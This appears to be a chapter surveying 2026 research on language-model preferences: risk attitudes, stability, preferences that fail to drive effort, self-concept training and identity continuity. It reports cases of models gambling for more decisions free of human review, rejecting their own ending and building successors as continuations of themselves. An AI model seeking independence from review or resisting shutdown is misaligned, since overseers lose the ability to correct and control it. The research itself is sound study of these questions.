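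Adding a third investment that was worse than both of the others also changed the odds between those two. On a scale where 1 means no change, Llama 3.1 (8B) had the best score, 0.920, which would correspond to the odds changing by a factor of about 1.2. Gemma 4 had the worst, 0.122, which would correspond to a factor of about 15. The models mostly kept the same order of preference, but the strength of their preferences changed, which matters when using a model's logits to measure how strong a preference is.

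All twelve models were averse to risk, though to very different degrees. Suppose one investment returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. Based on the estimates for each model, Qwen 3 (14B) would choose the riskier investment and Ministral 3 the safer one. Buchanan and Foster also retrained a Llama model to have whatever attitude to risk they specified, and its choices closely matched the target. Training can therefore give a model a coherent preference for a particular balance of risk and return.

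### Stability by calculation

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues found in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (November 2026) that newer models were usually more stable and closer to risk neutrality, meaning that they valued a gamble at its average payoff. In the main test, a model chose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a guaranteed 5 to 15 tokens (imaginary money, not pieces of text). The researchers repeated each choice fifty times and looked for the guaranteed amount at which the model switched from the gamble to the guaranteed tokens.

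GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The last figure is consistent with risk neutrality, because the offers were whole numbers and a risk-neutral model switches between 9 and 10. The researchers then reworded the prompt in dozens of ways that should not matter, such as replacing "50% chance" with "5 in 10 times". The switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed, while those of Claude Opus 5 shifted by 0.4 to 1.5 tokens, depending on the kind of rewording.

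The researchers attribute this to newer models increasingly calculating the expected value of each option and choosing the higher one, a method that gives the same answer however the question is worded. As evidence, they found that older models were closer to risk neutrality when they could see all the offers together or reason before answering, both of which make the calculation easier.

Realistic stories complicated this explanation. In some, a low result had a definite consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. Models that refused the gamble in these stories did so under almost every wording, although they were not maximizing expected value. When a story left it unclear whether caution was appropriate, small changes in wording affected the models' choices much more. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore tentatively suggest that stability comes from applying any single rule, whether or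 not that rule is to maximize expected value.

Older models could usually calculate the expected value too. In most model families, models that chose the option with the lower expected value still stated an expected value at least 93% of the time, and that value was rarely wrong. Newer models differed in that they ignored the story around the numbers more often. Among GPT replies that chose the option with the higher expected value, the share that did not engage with the story at all rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

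In one story, an AI system could accept a fixed limit on the decisions it made without human review or gamble on a higher limit. Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated that the gamble would allow an average of 45 independent decisions in every hundred, against 34 under the fixed limit, and chose to gamble. Opus 5 was offered a fixed limit of 14 and accepted it, on the grounds that independence was not something to maximize. Opus 5's choices were less stable across wordings, but they took into account that the numbers measured an AI's independence from human review.

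Stability in such a test is therefore weak evidence of a preference for the thing offered. A calculator programmed to pick the larger number would be just as stable, whether the numbers counted tokens, computer chips or independent decisions. Its choices would also satisfy stochastic dominance and expected utility theory, with utility equal to the number.

Two further results complicate the trend. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the average payoff was $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the average payoff for certainty. The researchers call this inconsistent, but one utility function could produce both attitudes if extra money matters less as the amounts grow. Opus 5.5 refused to answer many questions. On the story about independent decisions, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the safe option did, so even a very recent model's responses can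 depend heavily on the order of the options.

### Choosing work and then doing it

Choosing between imaginary tokens has no consequences for a model. *AI Revealed Preferences* tried to give choices consequences by having 20 models do the work they chose. Some choices concerned only the amount of work, such as whether to convert 20 or 40 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, or whether to invent 20 or 40 joke meanings for acronyms. Models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks that required equally long answers, and the difference was larger in more capable models.

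In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from people on the website Quora. The models also wrote whatever they liked, and a language model then composed questions that would lead to similar texts. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to the ones people had asked. This is a better sign of a lasting preference than many answers in a single format, because the models' free writing helped to predict their later choices. But the models also preferred well-written questions, and a language model had written the leisure questions, so their style may explain part of the result.

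More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycles. Some of the weaker models strongly favoured one position, which can cause cycles. Without the models with the strongest position biases, the correlation was −0.60. In a third experiment, on tasks from various occupations, the correlation without these models was only −0.25 and not statistically significant.

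It is hard to say how much the consequences mattered to the models. Sorting 160 words instead of 80 would take up part of a person's afternoon, but for a model it means producing more tokens, and nobody knows whether that is a burden to it. For the occupational tasks, the researchers also cut off answers after 300 tokens, but did not tell the models about this limit before they chose. Still, the choices determined what the models did next, so they can show more than stated preferences do.

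### Preferences that do not act as incentives

A model that prefers one outcome to another should work harder when its work can bring about the one it prefers. In June 2026, Zhou and Ackerman tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5.

They began by fitting utilities with the Thurstone method. The outcomes included saving various numbers of people of different religions or nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting political policies. Each model typically made about 9,100 choices in each of the four domains. The fitted utilities predicted the choices the researchers had set aside with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and at least 0.889 for every model in every domain.

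Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve. In the religious domain, saving a thousand people of any religion tended to rank near the top and saving one person near the bottom, so a rule based only on the number of lives saved would have predicted many of the choices. But accuracy was still 0.921 for policies, which offered no such numbers to compare. All seven models put mass deportation or a total ban on abortion among their least preferred policies, and two of them ranked saving one artificial intelligence about as low as saving one cockroach.

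Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote two texts from prompts that differed only in the promised outcome. One outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third.

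Zhou and Ackerman measured behaviour by the quality of the writing. Three other language models compared the two texts without seeing which outcome the sponsor had promised. They judged each pair in both orders, and the majority decided. The judges declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 pairs, and the win rates exclude these ties.

They also tested other changes to the prompt with the same judges, to find out whether the models could write better or worse when something gave them a reason to:

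| Text compared | Alternative | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome promised | Less preferred outcome promised | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal for the greatest possible effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Model told it is "world-class" | Model told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome promised | No outcome promised | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The promise of a preferred outcome made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the appeal for effort improved the writing in 25. The appeal made the reports on technical failures about 66 words longer on average, and the promise made them less than two words longer.

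Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several simple explanations. A larger difference in utility between the two outcomes did not reliably lead to a larger difference in quality. The models had not already reached their limit, because the appeal for effort easily beat the baseline, while texts written for preferred outcomes were no better than it. Letting the models reason before writing essays did not help either. The study cannot exclude a very small effect, but it would have detected one anywhere near as large as the appeal's.

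Alternatively, the models may have treated the promise as fiction. Someone who wants a sponsor to save a thousand lives will not write a better essay for that reason if she doubts that the sponsor exists. The result for harmful outcomes shows that the models did not ignore the sentence about the sponsor, but training may have taught them to react badly to any mention of certain harms, whether or not they expect the harm to occur. Researchers could test whether disbelief explains the results by letting models direct real donations and showing them evidence that earlier donations had arrived.

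It is also unclear whether the appeal for effort made the models try harder. The appeal led to longer texts with rarer words, which the judges tended to prefer. A model could have learned to write this way when someone asks for its best work, without connecting that style with winning competitions. Such a model might prefer an outcome and still not use the style that the judges rewarded.

Preferences may also affect a model's advice more than its performance. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their performance. A model that advises many people to donate to the causes it ranks highest can make a large difference even if its preferences don't improve the essays it writes. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences need not be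 a safety concern, but this holds only for preferences that do not influence behaviour in other ways. They also did not test the most capable models.

### What the gap means for the sufficiency thesis

According to the sufficiency thesis, any system that meets the formal conditions is an agent. The seven models look like counterexamples, since each has an orderly ranking that seems to have no influence on its work. But a defender of the thesis can deny that it applies to them, because Zhou and Ackerman did not show that the models meet all the conditions. They fitted utilities to choices between outcomes that were certain, which leaves open whether the models respect stochastic dominance or follow dominated plans. And the ranking that a model expresses when choosing between outcomes may not be stable across contexts, if the model shows no such ranking when it writes.

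This defence makes it much harder to show that any system meets the conditions. If an orderly ranking in one format is only weak evidence of the system's preferences in another, thousands of consistent answers to a questionnaire are not enough. We would have to observe the system in many of the situations where its preferences ought to matter.

The gap also doesn't show that the models are not agents. A model might pursue its user's goals well even if its answers about giraffes and tax policy have no effect on what it does. The appeal for effort changed the writing because it was part of the instructions, and these models may mainly follow instructions. If so, researchers looking for a model's preferences should study how it interprets its instructions rather than its opinions about distant outcomes.

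The result matters most for people who treat preferences as causes, as Dietrich and List do. If "preference" means only a pattern of choice, the utilities correctly describe the pattern in the questionnaire, and a different pattern elsewhere doesn't contradict them. But if a preference is an inner state that leads to action, we would expect it to affect more than one kind of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman looked for a second effect where it was reasonable to expect one and did not find it, so the fitted utilities are weaker evidence of such a state than their accuracy suggests.

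### Teaching a model what "I" refers to

To rank outcomes that concern itself, a system needs some idea of what it is, which is less obvious for a model than for a person. The same weights can run on a thousand computers at once, and each conversation may begin and end without affecting the others. When a model writes "I", the word might refer to the weights, the running program, the whole family of related models, a goal or a set of preferences.

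In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (October 2026), Hao and Ho trained five models on each of these five answers. For each answer, they used 1,200 short exchanges that only described what the model was and when it would cease to exist. One version learned, for example, that it was its weights and would end when no copy of them was left. They removed every exchange that expressed a wish, a value or an intention.

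They then told each model that a maintainer planned to end one of the five things and keep the others, and let it approve or reject the plan. In another test, the model chose which three of five features to carry over to a new system, and in what order. A third test described an identical copy running elsewhere and asked whether the copy was the model itself. The middle three columns give the change from the untrained models, in percentage points, in how often the trained models protected the thing they had learned to identify with:

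| "I" refers to | Rejects ending it | Ranks it first | Carries it over | Says an identical copy is itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | +45 | +74 | +54 | 70% |
| Running program | +52 | +45 | +32 | 0% |
| Model family | +27 | +55 | +71 | 39% |
| Goal | +8 | +46 | +11 | 80% |
| Preferences | +24 | +4 | +26 | 83% |

For the running program and the model family, the second test used the closest feature that a new system could inherit, such as stored conversations. The untrained models identified the copy as themselves less than 1% of the time.

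The training mostly made the models more willing to let the maintainer end the other things, rather than more protective in general. The versions that identified with their weights approved a shutdown 74% of the time if an identical copy would take over, but only 18% of the time if the replacement was an unrelated system. When Hao and Ho gave models control over a successor, the models that could exist in several copies tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.

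These results suggest that a model's self-description can affect which outcomes it treats as different. An engineer would see deleting one copy of the weights as a single event. Whether another copy exists matters a great deal to a model that describes itself as its weights, but makes no difference to one that describes itself as a running program. We can predict a model's answers only if we know how it describes the outcome.

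But the models only answered questions about imagined situations. Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that a model that rejects its deletion in its answers may do nothing to prevent it. The training data may also have supplied an aversion to ending as well as a definition, since people's writing is full of characters who do not want to end. A model that learns when it would end may continue the text as such a character would.

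A prompt can have similar effects without any training. Telling a model to identify with its weights, its character or something else can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal. The effect is less durable than that of training, since another prompt can assign a different identity.

Neither kind of experiment concerns a narrative. Hao and Ho's training exchanges describe what the model is and what would end it, but not what it has done before, why it did it or what it is about to do. In Velleman's loop, by contrast, the story includes the next action and the reasons for it. The experiments therefore support only the claim that a description of oneself can guide choices, not the claim that a story does so.

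### Talking like a stable self

A system may describe itself consistently without being guided by that description. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) makes this distinction precise for models that use stored notes, search results and other tools. At any given step, such a model can act only on what reaches it, so a note in its files has no influence until something retrieves it.

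An assistant's identity might have three parts: its name is Alice, it analyses data, and it must protect people's privacy. Suppose its context contains only the name at one step, only the job at the next, and only the privacy rule at the third. It would answer correctly about each part if we asked while that part was in its context. But all three could never guide the same choice, so it might publish someone's address while analysing data.

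Perrier and Bennett express this with two conditions on a stretch of time. Here p and q are two parts of an identity, and ◇p means "p is active at some step in this stretch". The weak condition is ◇p ∧ ◇q, and the strong condition is ◇(p ∧ q), which requires both to be active at the same step. The strong condition implies the weak one, but not the other way round. They propose scoring a system by the share of such stretches in which it meets each condition. If Alice met the weak condition in nine stretches out of ten and the strong one in four, her scores would be 0.9 and 0.4. Someone who only asked her about herself might never notice the difference.

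This proposal offers a definition and a way of measuring, but no experimental findings about actual systems. Even a perfect strong score would not show that an identity guides action. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the preferred outcome was in the prompt while the model was writing, yet it made no difference. The proposed measure also covers the model's context, notes and settings, but Hao and Ho put identity into the weights, where it affected answers without appearing in any of those places. Testing whether a description matters requires changing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes, as they did.

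Perrier and Bennett allow an identity to include a narrative, but their examples are lists of facts such as a name, a role and a rule. Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, asks for more. He proposes that a system remains the same partner in conversation only if it meets five requirements together:

- It remembers important facts and when it learned them.
- It keeps its goals until it completes or openly revises them.
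- It notices its own mistakes, and its corrections last.
- Its opinions and manner of speaking stay stable unless it has a reason to change them.
- It keeps to its role.

For example, a user mentions a food allergy in one conversation and, four conversations later, asks for help planning meals. The system should take the allergy into account without a reminder. Natangelo argues that current language models fail such tests because they keep nothing from one call to the next, and that making them larger will not help.

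Natangelo's test is still a proposal without procedures or pass marks, so no system has a score. It is also unclear whether all five requirements matter for agency, since a person whose manner of speaking changes from day to day can still finish a book. A model that reliably finds a stored note about an allergy and plans meals accordingly has done what the user needed, although Natangelo dismisses such notes as giving only the appearance of memory.

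His requirement that a system revise its goals openly comes closest to what a narrative might add, because a record of why a goal changed could help the system tell a change of mind from a malfunction. To test this, an experimenter could give one copy of a model a list of its past decisions and another copy the same decisions with the reasons that connected them, then secretly alter one decision in each record and see which copy detects the change. To show that the narrative itself helped, a third copy would need the same reasons as separate, unordered notes.
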